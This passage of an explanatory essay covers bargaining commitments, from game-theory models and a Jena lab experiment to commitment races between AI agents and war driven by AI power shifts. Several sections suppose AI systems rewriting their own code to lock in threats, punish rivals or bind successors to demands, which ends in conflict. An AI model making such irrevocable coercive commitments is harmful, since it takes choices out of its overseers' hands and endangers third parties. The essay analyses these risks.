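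This makes the game a version of Chicken with three equilibria. In two of them, one side binds itself and takes the whole surplus. In the third, each side chooses at random whether to try to bind itself. If the other side tries with probability *a*, and trying reduces a side's payoff by *c*, then trying yields 1 − *a* − *c* on average and staying unbound yields (1 − *a*)/2. These are equal when *a* = 1 − 2*c*, so each side tries with that probability. If *c* is 0.01, each side tries 98% of the time, and both try 96% of the time. Each side then receives an average of 0.01 from a surplus of 1.

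*Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), an earlier paper on irrevocable commitments, concluded from these outcomes that the parties cannot reach an efficient compromise even if they can compensate each other freely, and that the only alternative to costly conflict is a relationship in which one side has nearly all the authority. Two agents with perfect commitment devices might avoid an impasse if both knew which of them would give in. Without a precedent or some other cue, the random outcome is the natural prediction for two agents in identical positions.

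Ludovic Renou, in a 2009 paper, and Bade, Haeringer and Renou, in *Bilateral Commitment* (2006), found a more hopeful result. If commitments are certain to work, free and permanent, every equilibrium of the original game remains possible after the players gain the power to commit. An even split in bargaining can therefore survive, because if one side binds itself to half, the other can do no better than take the remaining half, and it loses nothing by binding itself to that half.

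This theorem is consistent with Ellingsen and Miettinen. It establishes that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but there are others, including one in which both sides demand everything and get nothing. The theorem also needs all three conditions. If binding oneself costs even a little, it is a waste of money to do so for a demand of half. If a commitment might fail, even with a small probability, each side has a reason to gamble on being the only one bound.

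### When backing down has a price

In the cases so far, a bound player could not give in at all, but many real commitments can be broken at a cost. The buyer with the $5,000 bet, for example, could have paid it if the house had been worth enough to him. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) studied players who bind themselves to a share of a cake and can later revoke the commitment at a known cost. Under certain assumptions about these costs, there is a single equilibrium, in which a player gets a larger share if each further concession would cost it more. The ability to commit then changes how the players divide the surplus without destroying any of it.

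Dutta examined costs of backing down that are uncertain when the players make their demands but become almost public afterwards. His example is the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare, who in 2011 demanded an anti-corruption law on terms that the government rejected. Neither side could know in advance how the public would react. Hazare drew enormous crowds, so everyone could see that he would lose a lot of public sympathy if he retreated. The government had less sympathy to lose and eventually backed down.

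Suppose that player A demands 0.7 and player B demands 0.6, and that backing down carries the same penalty for either of them. If A concedes, it gets the 0.4 that B left it, minus the penalty. If B concedes, it gets only 0.3 minus the penalty. At a penalty of 0.35, A can gain by conceding and B can't, so A gives way. At a penalty below 0.3, either could gain by conceding, and it isn't obvious who should. Dutta shows that if each player observes the penalty with a small error, the uncertainty leads A to concede, because it demanded more. Only a penalty above 0.4 leads to an impasse.

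A greedy demand strengthens the opponent's commitment because the opponent would gain little by conceding. Each player wants to demand slightly less than the other, and they undercut each other until their demands are compatible. Dutta finds that impasse never occurs in this case if the players choose definite demands. If the two costs are independent, impasse also disappears as long as high costs are common enough.

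Ellingsen and Miettinen's players face no such penalty for demanding more, because their devices are exactly as likely to hold at a demand of 1 as at a demand of 0.6. Dutta himself finds that impasse returns if backing down must be either free or ruinous. The models reach different conclusions partly because they assume different kinds of commitment device. A politician who backs down may be embarrassed a little or a lot, whereas a program that rejects every offer below a fixed threshold is closer to all or nothing, since it either works or has a flaw, and a high threshold doesn't make a flaw more likely. If AI systems bind themselves with such programs, the pessimistic model probably describes them better than it describes politicians. If their devices instead let them retreat for a penalty that grew with the size of the retreat, they would be closer to Muthoo's case.

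Impasse can also disappear if one side sees the other's attempt to commit, and its exact demand, before choosing its own.

### Delay instead of deadlock

In these models the surplus vanishes at the first impasse, but in practice the parties can usually meet again. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) lets the bargaining go on indefinitely. Commitments lapse at random times, and a negotiator whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. The outcome is a war of attrition, in which both sides hold out and the surplus shrinks while they wait. According to Miettinen, the eventual winner no longer takes everything, and the split depends on both sides' patience and on how quickly commitments lapse.

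When two agents are already bound to incompatible demands, more durable commitments waste more of the surplus, just as more reliable commitments did more damage in the one-off game. As a made-up example, suppose the surplus loses 1% of its value each day until one agent's commitment lapses and that agent gives in. If each commitment has a 10% chance of lapsing on any day, the agents wait about five days on average and lose 5% of the surplus. If the chance is 1%, they wait an average of 50 days and lose 34%. At 0.1%, they lose 83%.

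Records of real disputes allow a rough test. If commitments lapse at a constant rate, a strike that has lasted a month should be as likely to end tomorrow as one that began yesterday. By contrast, models in which delay comes from private information mostly predict that a dispute becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts, as each side learns about the other. In his review, Miettinen cites a study that found American labour disputes ended at a constant rate, and one of car-injury insurance claims in which the rate did not rise. But a study of British health-insurance claims found a rising rate. The evidence is mixed, and a constant rate could have causes other than lapsing commitments.

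A delay may harm people who take no part in the negotiation. Miettinen mentions a study by Gruber and Kleiner of nurses' strikes in New York State, which found that the strikes raised deaths in hospital by 18.3%.

### Many parties, each with a veto

With more than two parties, the result depends on how many of them have to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) analyses negotiations among three or more players that continue until they reach a deal. At the start of each round, every player can try to commit to rejecting any proposal that gives it less than some threshold. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, and a successful commitment lasts only for that round. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division, and the others vote on it.

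If the deal needs everyone's consent, an equilibrium with wasteful delay always exists. Equilibria without delay exist only if commitments are likely enough to hold and there are few enough players. Delay gets worse as the number of players grows. But under any majority rule, even one that requires all but one player to agree, no equilibrium involves delay.

Competition explains the sudden change. Suppose five parties are dividing 100 units and four votes are enough. A party that has bound itself to demand 60 will be left out, because the proposer can find three others who want less, so no party gains by binding itself to a high demand. But if all five must agree, the proposer has to meet the demand or wait for the commitment to fail. Miettinen and Vanberg's examples of bodies that struggle with unanimity include the European Union, the World Trade Organization and NATO, where in 2022 Turkey's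 president publicly objected to Finland and Sweden joining.

A unanimity rule protects each party from a deal that would harm it. Miettinen and Vanberg deliberately leave such harm out of their model, so their result doesn't show that majority rule is better overall. A group of AI agents negotiating over a shared resource would face the same choice between unanimity and majority rule. If each agent's owner insists on a veto, the agents have more reason to bind themselves, and adding agents makes the delay longer. Under majority rule, the other agents can outvote an owner, who may then lose something they never agreed to give up.

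### An experiment with twelve euros

For *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) ran a laboratory experiment in Jena, Germany, to test how people use commitments. They had 288 students bargain in pairs, each with a proposer and a responder, over how to divide 12 euros in whole-euro amounts. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student played 16 rounds, always against a new opponent.

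The experimenters used three versions of the game. The first was the ordinary Ultimatum Game, in which the responder secretly set the lowest offer she would accept. In the second, the proposer saw the responder's minimum before making an offer, so the minimum worked as a commitment. In the third, both players made commitments at the same time and then saw each other's. Commitments cost nothing, always worked and could not be undone.

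Players who cared only about money would behave very differently in these games. In the Ultimatum Game, the proposer would keep all 12 euros. A responder who could commit would demand 10 and leave the proposer the 2 euros he could get anyway. When both could commit, theory alone allows many outcomes, including an even split. Chlaß and Miettinen narrowed these down by assuming that no one makes a commitment that can only hurt him. A proposer loses nothing by waiting to see the responder's demand and offering exactly that, so he should not commit, and the responder should again take 10. Miettinen and Perea (2015) derived the same reversal for players who alternate offers in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*. The theory predicted agreement in all three games.

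The students used their commitments to make moderate demands. Responders committed to about 6.4 euros on average, and none demanded 10. When both sides could commit, proposers committed as well, and by the last rounds almost everyone had settled on 5 or 6. Agreement was then close to 100% in both commitment games. In the Ultimatum Game, proposers' demands grew over time and responders kept rejecting many of them. By the last round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when only responders could commit than in the Ultimatum Game, and 26 points more likely when both sides could. Responders earned over 2 euros more than in the Ultimatum Game, and proposers earned about the same.

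So the power to commit made these bargainers better off as a pair, even when both had it. This is good evidence against the idea that people with binding devices will always demand everything. But it doesn't test the *q*² result, which requires commitments that are costly and sometimes fail. The students' commitments were free and never failed, and an even split was one of the available equilibria. A doctoral dissertation by Giwa (2010), which Miettinen mentions briefly, reports results that support the 2008 model.

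Chlaß and Miettinen describe a less encouraging experiment, in which Chen, Wang and Zong (2024) let responders choose how much it would cost them to back down from their minimum. Responders learned the proposer's commitment before choosing in some versions but not in others. Their own commitments were much the same either way, so the risk of an impasse did not seem to restrain them.

### Would AI bargainers be as fair?

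Chlaß and Miettinen argue that a preference for fairness doesn't fully explain the even splits. The responder who commits first has nearly the same incentives as the proposer in the Ultimatum Game, so a preference for equal shares alone should lead both to ask for about the same amount, but the proposers asked for much more.

One explanation that fits better is reciprocity, in which people's goodwill depends on the options the other side has left them. In Chlaß and Miettinen's version, a player who can no longer reach an equal split turns spiteful and counts each euro the opponent gets as a loss of, say, two thirds of a euro. Such a responder accepts an offer of 4 euros in the Ultimatum Game, since refusing would still leave the proposer 2. But if she commits to demanding 7, the proposer can keep only 5, and if he is equally spiteful, he values that deal at 5 − ⅔ × 7, or about 0.33. He would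 rather take his 2 euros and leave her with nothing. The responder can foresee this, so she demands no more than 6. Chlaß and Miettinen find that a concern for equal freedom of choice also fits the data.

In the reciprocity account, fear of a costly refusal keeps demands down. But an AI agent that cared only about its owner's money would accept any committed demand up to 10 euros, and an opponent that knew this would have no reason to stop at 6. If two such agents had commitment devices that cost little and sometimes failed, they would be in the position that Ellingsen and Miettinen analysed in 2008.

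Language models learn from human writing, so they may well pick up the habit of splitting things evenly. It is unclear whether the habit would survive training to get the best deal for an owner, or whether an agent would refuse an unfair deal if that left its owner worse off. The students also needed practice. When both sides could commit, agreement rose by about two percentage points a round, but agents that meet once over something important would have no chance to practice.

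A sense of fairness doesn't help either if the two sides disagree about what is fair. In the Jena game, the responder might think it fair to split the 12 euros equally, with 6 for each. The proposer might think it fair to keep the 2 euros he gets without a deal and split the other 10 equally, which gives him 7 and her 5. If both bind themselves to the share they consider fair, their demands add up to 13 euros, and there is no deal.

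## The incentive to commit before the other side does

In the Jena experiment, the rules determined who could commit first. Outside a laboratory, agents choose when to commit, which may lead to a commitment race, in which each agent wants to bind itself before the others do, even if that means deciding with less knowledge.

### Kokotajlo's argument

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, set out the argument in terms of "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent ignores history, so if a bully has taken away its good options, it picks the best remaining one and does not hold the bullying against him.

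A consequentialist will therefore yield to an opponent who has already committed, since resisting can no longer change what the opponent does. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards for this reason, and also bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating.

Each agent therefore gains by binding itself first, whether the agents are playing Chicken, making threats or dividing a resource. Concern for reputation can weaken this incentive, but it may not be enough when the stakes of a single encounter are high. Even in repeated games, many outcomes that heavily favor one side can be stable, and an agent that commits first may be able to choose the one it prefers.

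An agent is effectively second to commit if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, and it can learn this by prediction. If B works out on Monday that A will bind itself on Tuesday whatever happens, B is second even if it then commits before A does.

Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself before it knows much about the others, and some of these commitments will be disastrous in combination. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs with general, human-like abilities that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war.

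These two rules can conflict. In a hypothetical case, agents A and B divide 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent two thirds of the most it could use, which is 66.7 for A and 33.3 for B. If each agent insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 116.7.

Kokotajlo wasn't certain that the problem was big, and he did not present this as the default outcome. But he answered the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among people today. An AI could bind itself just by altering its code, could more easily convince others that it had done so, and might be harder to retaliate against. Reputation might also restrain it less, and people do fight where no authority stops them. The most doubtful premise is probably that AI systems will be consequentialists in his narrow sense, since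 people who turn down unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game are not.

### Why each side commits too soon

An agent that waits can make a better-informed commitment, but the other agent may commit first. Suppose two agents will divide 100 units and can study the problem for up to ten days before committing. The first to commit takes 80 units and leaves 20 for the other. If both choose the same day, each is equally likely to be first. A commitment made on day 0 has a 50% chance of being sound, and each day of study adds 5 percentage points. If the commitment is unsound, both agents get nothing.

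| Both plan to commit on | Each expects | An agent that goes a day earlier expects |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 50 | 76 |
| Day 5 | 37.5 | 56 |
| Day 1 | 27.5 | 40 |
| Day 0 | 25 | – |

The two agents do best collectively by waiting until day 10. But each gains by committing a day before the other plans to, so both move their plans earlier until they commit on day 0 and expect half of what they would have had by waiting.

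Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a growing pot or let it grow. Each would rather claim it one turn before the other does, so backward induction predicts that the first player will end the game immediately. He uses the same reasoning to answer the objection that intelligent agents would see the disaster coming. They may see the general danger and still find it better to commit early, and agents that commit early have had less time to become wise.

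The race stops when another day of study is worth more than going first. If a commitment on day 0 had a 10% chance of being sound, an agent that rushed would expect a payoff of 8. If both agents waited until day 1, it would expect 27.5. The argument therefore implies that agents will commit earlier than is good for them collectively, but not that they will commit without any thought.

### Lost flexibility, and a race in knowledge

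An agent that binds itself early also gives up the chance to respond to what it learns later. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks the reader to imagine what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to carrying out the threat.

Generous commitments can also do harm. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Red Lobster, an American restaurant chain that committed to a fixed "Endless Shrimp" offer, which customers could adapt to and which some people blamed for the chain's bankruptcy. They also warn that in a network of agents, commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade and do far more damage.

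One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that these downsides should make agents cautious. People are reluctant to swear serious oaths even though they can break them, so an agent that could not break its commitments should be much more reluctant. An agent that is better at predicting consequences also loses less by committing. The reader concluded that winning the race depends more on knowledge than on speed, and that powerful agents will usually beat weaker ones.

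Kokotajlo agreed that knowledge matters as well as time, but he didn't think more knowledge always means more power. Suppose an ignorant agent commits to a plan that benefits it, and to war if anyone refuses. A better-informed agent that foresees this, and cares only about consequences, will go along with the plan. A powerful agent with excellent intelligence about its rivals could therefore be at a disadvantage, because it would be the first to learn of their commitments. But the ignorant agent is gambling, because it can't know whether it will meet someone who yields.

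*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, argued that agents need not hurry to commit, because each can think for as long as it likes and look at the other's commitment only after making its own. If both then demand slightly too much, they can limit the damage by punishing in proportion. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves over, plus half a unit of the other's share for every unit by which it ends up short of that demand. Two agents that each demanded 51% would end up with 47% each.

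Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might exempt opponents who committed without knowing about the exemption. The agent loses less by yielding to them than by fighting, and the exemption can't have encouraged them to commit. But if agents make such exemptions, committing blindly and early becomes advantageous again. The proportional punishments might still help, since they keep a small overlap between demands from destroying everything. For example, under the same formula, two demands for 60% would leave each side with 20%.

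### Two demands for 60 per cent

Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, in which two attempts to commit end in impasse with probability *q*², assumes that neither side sees the other's attempt in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gave an example in 2026 of how this could happen. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs some time to verify what the other has done.

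If verification were instant, the slower AI would see that the other had locked in 60% and could settle for the remaining 40%. With a delay, it may lock in its own 60% before it finds out, and the demands then add up to 120%. Suppose each AI independently commits at some point in a ten-hour period, with every moment equally likely. The chance of a clash is 19% if verification takes one hour and 75% if it takes five.

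Those figures depend on the two AIs committing at times spread out over the period. A race pushes both to commit near the start, and if they commit at the same instant, even a very short delay is enough for a clash.

The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that conditional demands may not avoid the problem. Each AI could demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an AI known to back down gives the other a reason to make a high demand, so each may decide to keep its own demand unconditional.

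Suppose the AIs would split the resource equally if both were willing to back down. An AI that makes an unconditional demand gets 60% instead of 50% if the other is willing to back down, but nothing instead of 40% if the other has also made an unconditional demand. It should therefore make its demand unconditional if it thinks the chance that the other has done so is below one in five. Faster verification doesn't remove this part of the harm, because two AIs that have decided to ignore what they see will clash anyway.

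### Updatelessness

An agent's way of making decisions can also lead it to ignore what it sees. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received new information. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats resolving to decide this way as a commitment in itself.

The usual illustration is a fair coin toss. On heads, a stranger asks the agent for $100. On tails, the stranger gives the agent $1,000 only if it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks pointless. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

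The same reasoning can protect the target of a threat. In the threat game, the target lost 4 by giving in and 8 if it was punished, so it gave in when it saw that the threatener was committed. An updateless target instead asks which policy would have been best beforehand. Suppose it expects everyone to threaten a target known to give in, but only one threatener in ten to threaten a target known to refuse. It then loses 0.8 on average by refusing, compared with 4 by giving in. But if nine in ten would still threaten a target known to refuse, it loses 7.2 on average by refusing.

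Two updateless agents can still collide. In the earlier game of Chicken, driving straight was the better choice for a driver who thought the other was less than 10% likely to do the same. If both agents initially put that chance at 5%, both adopt a policy of driving straight whatever they later learn, and each loses 10. The collision results from their initial beliefs rather than from the timing of their commitments.

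Martín Soto argues that the incentive to commit first is hard to escape. Thinking about an opponent is itself a way of learning what the opponent will do, so an agent worried about manipulation may want to fix its policy before it thinks very hard. It can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then choosing which information to use, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

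Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self must still decide which information may affect the agent's later actions, and that agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently.

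*Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents that commit before they have thought of some relevant possibility, as early AIs might under the pressure of a race. It proposes that when an agent becomes aware of the possibility, it revise its starting beliefs and then reconsider its plan. This could correct some early mistakes, but two agents' revised beliefs could still lead them to clash. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the concept, and was later glad that he had not been able to commit to it.

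### Would capable agents avoid the trap?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when they face an opponent who seems committed. Suppose he is dividing $10 with another agent and considers $5 each to be fair. If the other agent demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below five sixths, and if it demands $9, slightly below five ninths. In both cases the other agent expects slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than its fair share, however early it committed to the demand.

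Soto replies that the other agent can use the same method. If it considers $6 fair, it can punish anyone who insists on $5 to give them a reason to adopt its standard. Each agent is then trying to shape the other's behaviour, and whether that looks worthwhile to an agent depends on its early beliefs. Soto sees no convincing reason to expect most superintelligent AIs to start with compatible beliefs.

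Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. A machine that gets better at Go will find it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of itself. Likewise, more intelligent bargainers may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. He thinks it is less likely than not that most superintelligent AIs would coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

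The incentive to commit first depends largely on what agents expect of one another before they commit. Yudkowsky's rule deters only opponents who anticipate it. Kokotajlo expects that agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle these situations well, but he worries that developers may build cruder agents. An agent built on standard game theory, for example, would yield to an opponent that had already committed. He also notes that the incentive reverses if agents expect to meet many others who refuse to yield, since aggressive commitments then mostly lead to fights.

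No one can test these predictions on superintelligent AIs yet. Yudkowsky's rule has an advantage even if Soto is right that standards of fairness will differ. When one agent demands $6 and the other considers $5 fair, the deal fails about one time in six under the rule, whereas it would fail every time if both agents made fixed demands for those amounts.

### The boomerang protocol

The proposed boomerang protocol would make hasty commitments less dangerous by delaying when they become binding. In a game of Chicken, a steering wheel thrown out of the window would come back once, and the driver could catch it or let it go.

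Agents would publish their commitments on a shared system that timestamps them, such as the Ethereum blockchain or an international body. Each commitment becomes binding after a fixed delay, say one minute. Before then, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. An agent may make this decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own commitment becomes binding after the other agent's.

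Suppose Alice commits at 0:01 to driving straight, and Bob, who hasn't heard yet, does the same at 0:02. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Here Bob finds out in time and submits a decision to withdraw his commitment unless Alice withdraws hers. Alice knows he has this option, so she keeps her commitment and he swerves. Another rule lets Alice make her decision conditional on a later offer from Bob. He might offer to pay her a little if they both stop, which could be better for both.

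The decisions are sealed because an agent that could prove early that it would not withdraw would start a new race to commit first. For the same reason, anyone who learns a decision too soon can cancel the commitment.

The protocol would prevent the clash between the two 60% demands if its delay were long enough for verification and the slower AI were willing to back down. The slower AI would then get 40% instead of nothing. Both AIs would still hurry to publish first, because the faster one would get its 60%.

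The proposal works only if agents find it easier, cheaper or more convincing to commit on the shared system than elsewhere. Otherwise, an agent in a hurry could bind itself by other means. The proposal describes meeting this condition as its hardest part. An agent might also get around the sealing by announcing its decision and paying a reliable proxy to submit it. Bob might refuse to withdraw, either to build a reputation for ruthlessness or because he is updateless and settled on that policy beforehand.

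The proposal recommends adopting the protocol early. Agents that don't yet know whether they will be fast or slow have a reason to accept it, but an agent that already has an advantage would probably oppose it.

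## How binding promises prevent conflict

The boomerang protocol is meant for agents that commit themselves too readily. Some scholars instead trace wars to a lack of reliable commitments. If they are right, AI systems with good commitment devices could avoid many conflicts of the kind human governments have fought.

### Why rational states should settle

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states would do better to settle on terms that match the likely result of a war than to fight it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrated this with two players dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the $100. War is worth $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that leaves each of them more than $30. Unequal strength doesn't change the argument. If one player would win four times in five, war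 is worth $60 to that player and nothing to the other, so both prefer a split of $80 and $20.

The argument assumes that the players don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thought indivisibility was rarely a real obstacle, since states can pay each other or link one issue to another. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that states have an alternative to war even when they can't divide a territory. If one state would have a 60% chance of winning the territory in a war, the two states could hold a lottery with the same odds and keep whatever the war would have destroyed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* uses the example of a holy site to explain why such a lottery might fail. The state that loses the draw has no reason to give up the site unless something binds it to the result.

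That leaves two reasons for rational states to fight. One is that they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If both players in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would demand at least $80, and no split could satisfy both. Fearon's historical case is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not just tell Russia how good its army was, because Russia would not have believed it. Explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

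The other reason states fight is that they can't always trust an opponent to keep an agreement. Powell thinks private information explains the start of many wars better than their length. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time both sides usually knew each other's strength well. He also points to Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty had been the main cause of the war, learning more about Hitler's aims should have made a settlement easier.

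### A rising power that cannot promise restraint

The most important case is a shift in the balance of power. Suppose two states divide 100 units of some resource in each of two years. If they go to war, each side loses 10 units and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning a war in the first year but only a 30% chance in the second.

If the declining state attacks in the first year, it expects 80% of 200 units, minus 10, which is 150. To prevent this, the rising state could offer it all 100 of the first year's units. But in the second year the rising state could expect 60 units from fighting, so it wouldn't settle for less, and the declining state can't count on more than 40. Peace is worth at most 140 units to the declining state, so it attacks.

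| | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year | 150 | 30 |
| Peace without a binding promise, at its best for the declining state | 140 | 60 |
| Binding promise of 80 units a year to the declining state | 160 | 40 |

A binding promise removes the reason for war. If the rising state can bind itself to leave its rival 80 units a year, both states get 10 more than they would from fighting. The rising state would like to break this promise in the second year, when it could get at least 60 units instead of 20. But it benefits from being unable to break it, because otherwise it would have faced a war in the first year.

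The states in this example know each other's strength and intentions perfectly. As Fearon stressed, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later.

A slower shift might not lead to war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 70%, it could expect 60 units from fighting in the second year, so the rising state would have to offer it at least that much. With the first year's 100 units, peace would be worth at least 160. Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus from agreeing. In his version of the model, war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of everything in dispute, and very patient states fight if the declining side's chance of winning will drop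 by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, for example, they stay at peace when the drop is 25 percentage points or less. Fearon instead assumed a one-off cost. Very patient states will then fight over much smaller shifts, because that cost is small compared with what they could gain or lose later.

Fearon found traces of this logic in the origins of the First World War. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia might have wanted to promise that it would not press too hard in the Balkans. Nobody could have enforced such a promise once Russia was stronger, so it was hardly worth proposing. Fearon doubted that fear of decline was enough to cause the war, but thought it made Germany much more willing to risk one. Similarly, in 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to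 demand more.

A similar problem arises when attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose that whoever attacks first in the $100 example has an 80% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $60 to each player, and no split of $100 can give both of them that much. An even split would still be better for both than a war with even odds, but each would need a reliable promise that the other won't strike. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

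Even successful deterrence may not bring lasting peace if it is expensive. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If two states could bind themselves to smaller arsenals, both would save that money, and neither would have to consider attacking to end the expense.

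Threats can occasionally prevent conflict, as promises do. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls to 50% and the rising state sets the terms in the second year. The rising state would offer 40 units, which is what the declining state could expect from fighting, so peace would be worth at most 140 to the declining state and it would attack in the first year. But if the declining state could bind itself to fight in the second year for anything less than 55 units, the rising state would rather give up 55 than go to war. Peace would then be worth up to 155, and the declining state would not need to attack early. Fearon noted this possibility in his own model. The threat works only if the rising state has not already bound itself to a lower offer.

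### Restraint between rivals in AI

Advanced AI could cause an unusually large and fast shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both of Fearon's causes, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory to conflict between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities, and argues that sudden increases in AI capabilities would make credible bargains difficult.

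Such a large shift would make it hard for the United States to reassure its adversaries in the way that *Demonstrating Restraint* considers. A fine that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. Intentions can also change when a new government takes office, or when the same leaders gain far more power.

Some costly signals would do little to help adversaries tell a restrained government from an aggressive one. Suppose that the United States spends 10 units on a gesture that doesn't affect what it can do later, to avoid a preventive war that would cost it 50. Both kinds of government would find this worthwhile, and an aggressive one would also keep the opportunity to dominate its rivals.

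A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise is more promising, because it affects the later decision about whether to keep the promise. Public promises work this way when voters or allies punish leaders who break them. But American voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world might not care much about its reputation. *Demonstrating Restraint* also discusses escrow, in which the United States would put up assets that it would recover only if it kept its promise. But if domination is worth 1,000 units to an aggressive government, losing 100 units in escrow won't stop it.

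Guarantees that remove the option avoid this problem because they don't need to outweigh the temptation. The United States could build AI systems that lacked the abilities needed to overpower other countries, or that refused to use them even when their operators asked. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and even if they could, adversaries would need to check the systems they knew about and confirm that there were no secret ones. A system with no military purpose might also invent something that the armed forces could use, or help to build a successor without the restriction. Making each generation pass the restriction on to the next would require goals that are hard to change, which would make mistakes harder to correct.

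However, preventing an attack may not require complete reassurance. Suppose an adversary would lose 30 units by attacking, which would certainly remove the danger, and 100 units by being overpowered. It attacks if it puts the chance of being overpowered above 30%. Say it thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give any country such an advantage, an 80% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 90% chance that the United States would then abuse it. The combined probability is 36%, so it attacks. Measures that lowered the chance of abuse to 70% would reduce the combined probability to 28% and prevent the war, even though the adversary would still expect the United States to abuse its power if it could. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly concludes, without using numbers, that its proposals are weakest against an adversary certain of American dominance and ill will, and more useful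 against one with realistic doubts.

### Threatening sabotage when promises are not believed

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence for rivals that don't trust one another, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. According to a summary of the same title in the AI Safety Newsletter, a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, which would endanger its rivals, or lose control, which would endanger everyone. Rivals have a reason to sabotage the project either way, for example by cyberattack, and the threat of sabotage may be enough to deter the state from pursuing it. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers refrain from attacking for fear of retaliation.

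The proposal starts from the same situation as the power-shift example. A state that expects to be overtaken, and can't rely on its rival's restraint, would rather act now. If it prefers sabotage to being overtaken, it needs no commitment device, and in Schelling's terms it is giving a warning rather than making a threat. A believable promise of restraint from its rival would weaken its motive for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the proposal against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and argued that capable states would probably threaten any AI project that seemed an imminent danger to their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* objects that they assert that states can't trust their rivals with superintelligence but don't consider whether a state could deliberately build that trust.

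Whether rivals would carry out the sabotage depends on what it would achieve. Suppose that a rival would lose 100 units if it were overtaken, and that sabotage would reduce the chance of this only from 60% to 40%, perhaps because the project could recover within months. Sabotage would then reduce the rival's expected loss by 20 units. If the rival expected to lose 30 units to retaliation, it would hold back, and a developer that knew this could ignore the threat. Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks are, and *Demonstrating Restraint* places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

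AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also raises the issue of whether rivals can detect each other's projects. If a project is worth 100 units to a state when nobody interferes, and sabotage would leave the state 50 units worse off than if it had never started, then the threat of sabotage deters the state only if the chance of sabotage is above two thirds. A rival that would notice only half of such projects can't deter the state, however ready it is to act. Poor visibility could also lead a rival to sabotage a harmless project by mistake.

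The threat of sabotage, like most threats, includes a promise not to act against those who comply. A state gains nothing by staying within agreed limits if its rivals may sabotage its data centres anyway. For deterrence by sabotage to work, rivals would therefore still need some way to commit to leaving permitted projects alone.

### Programs that read each other

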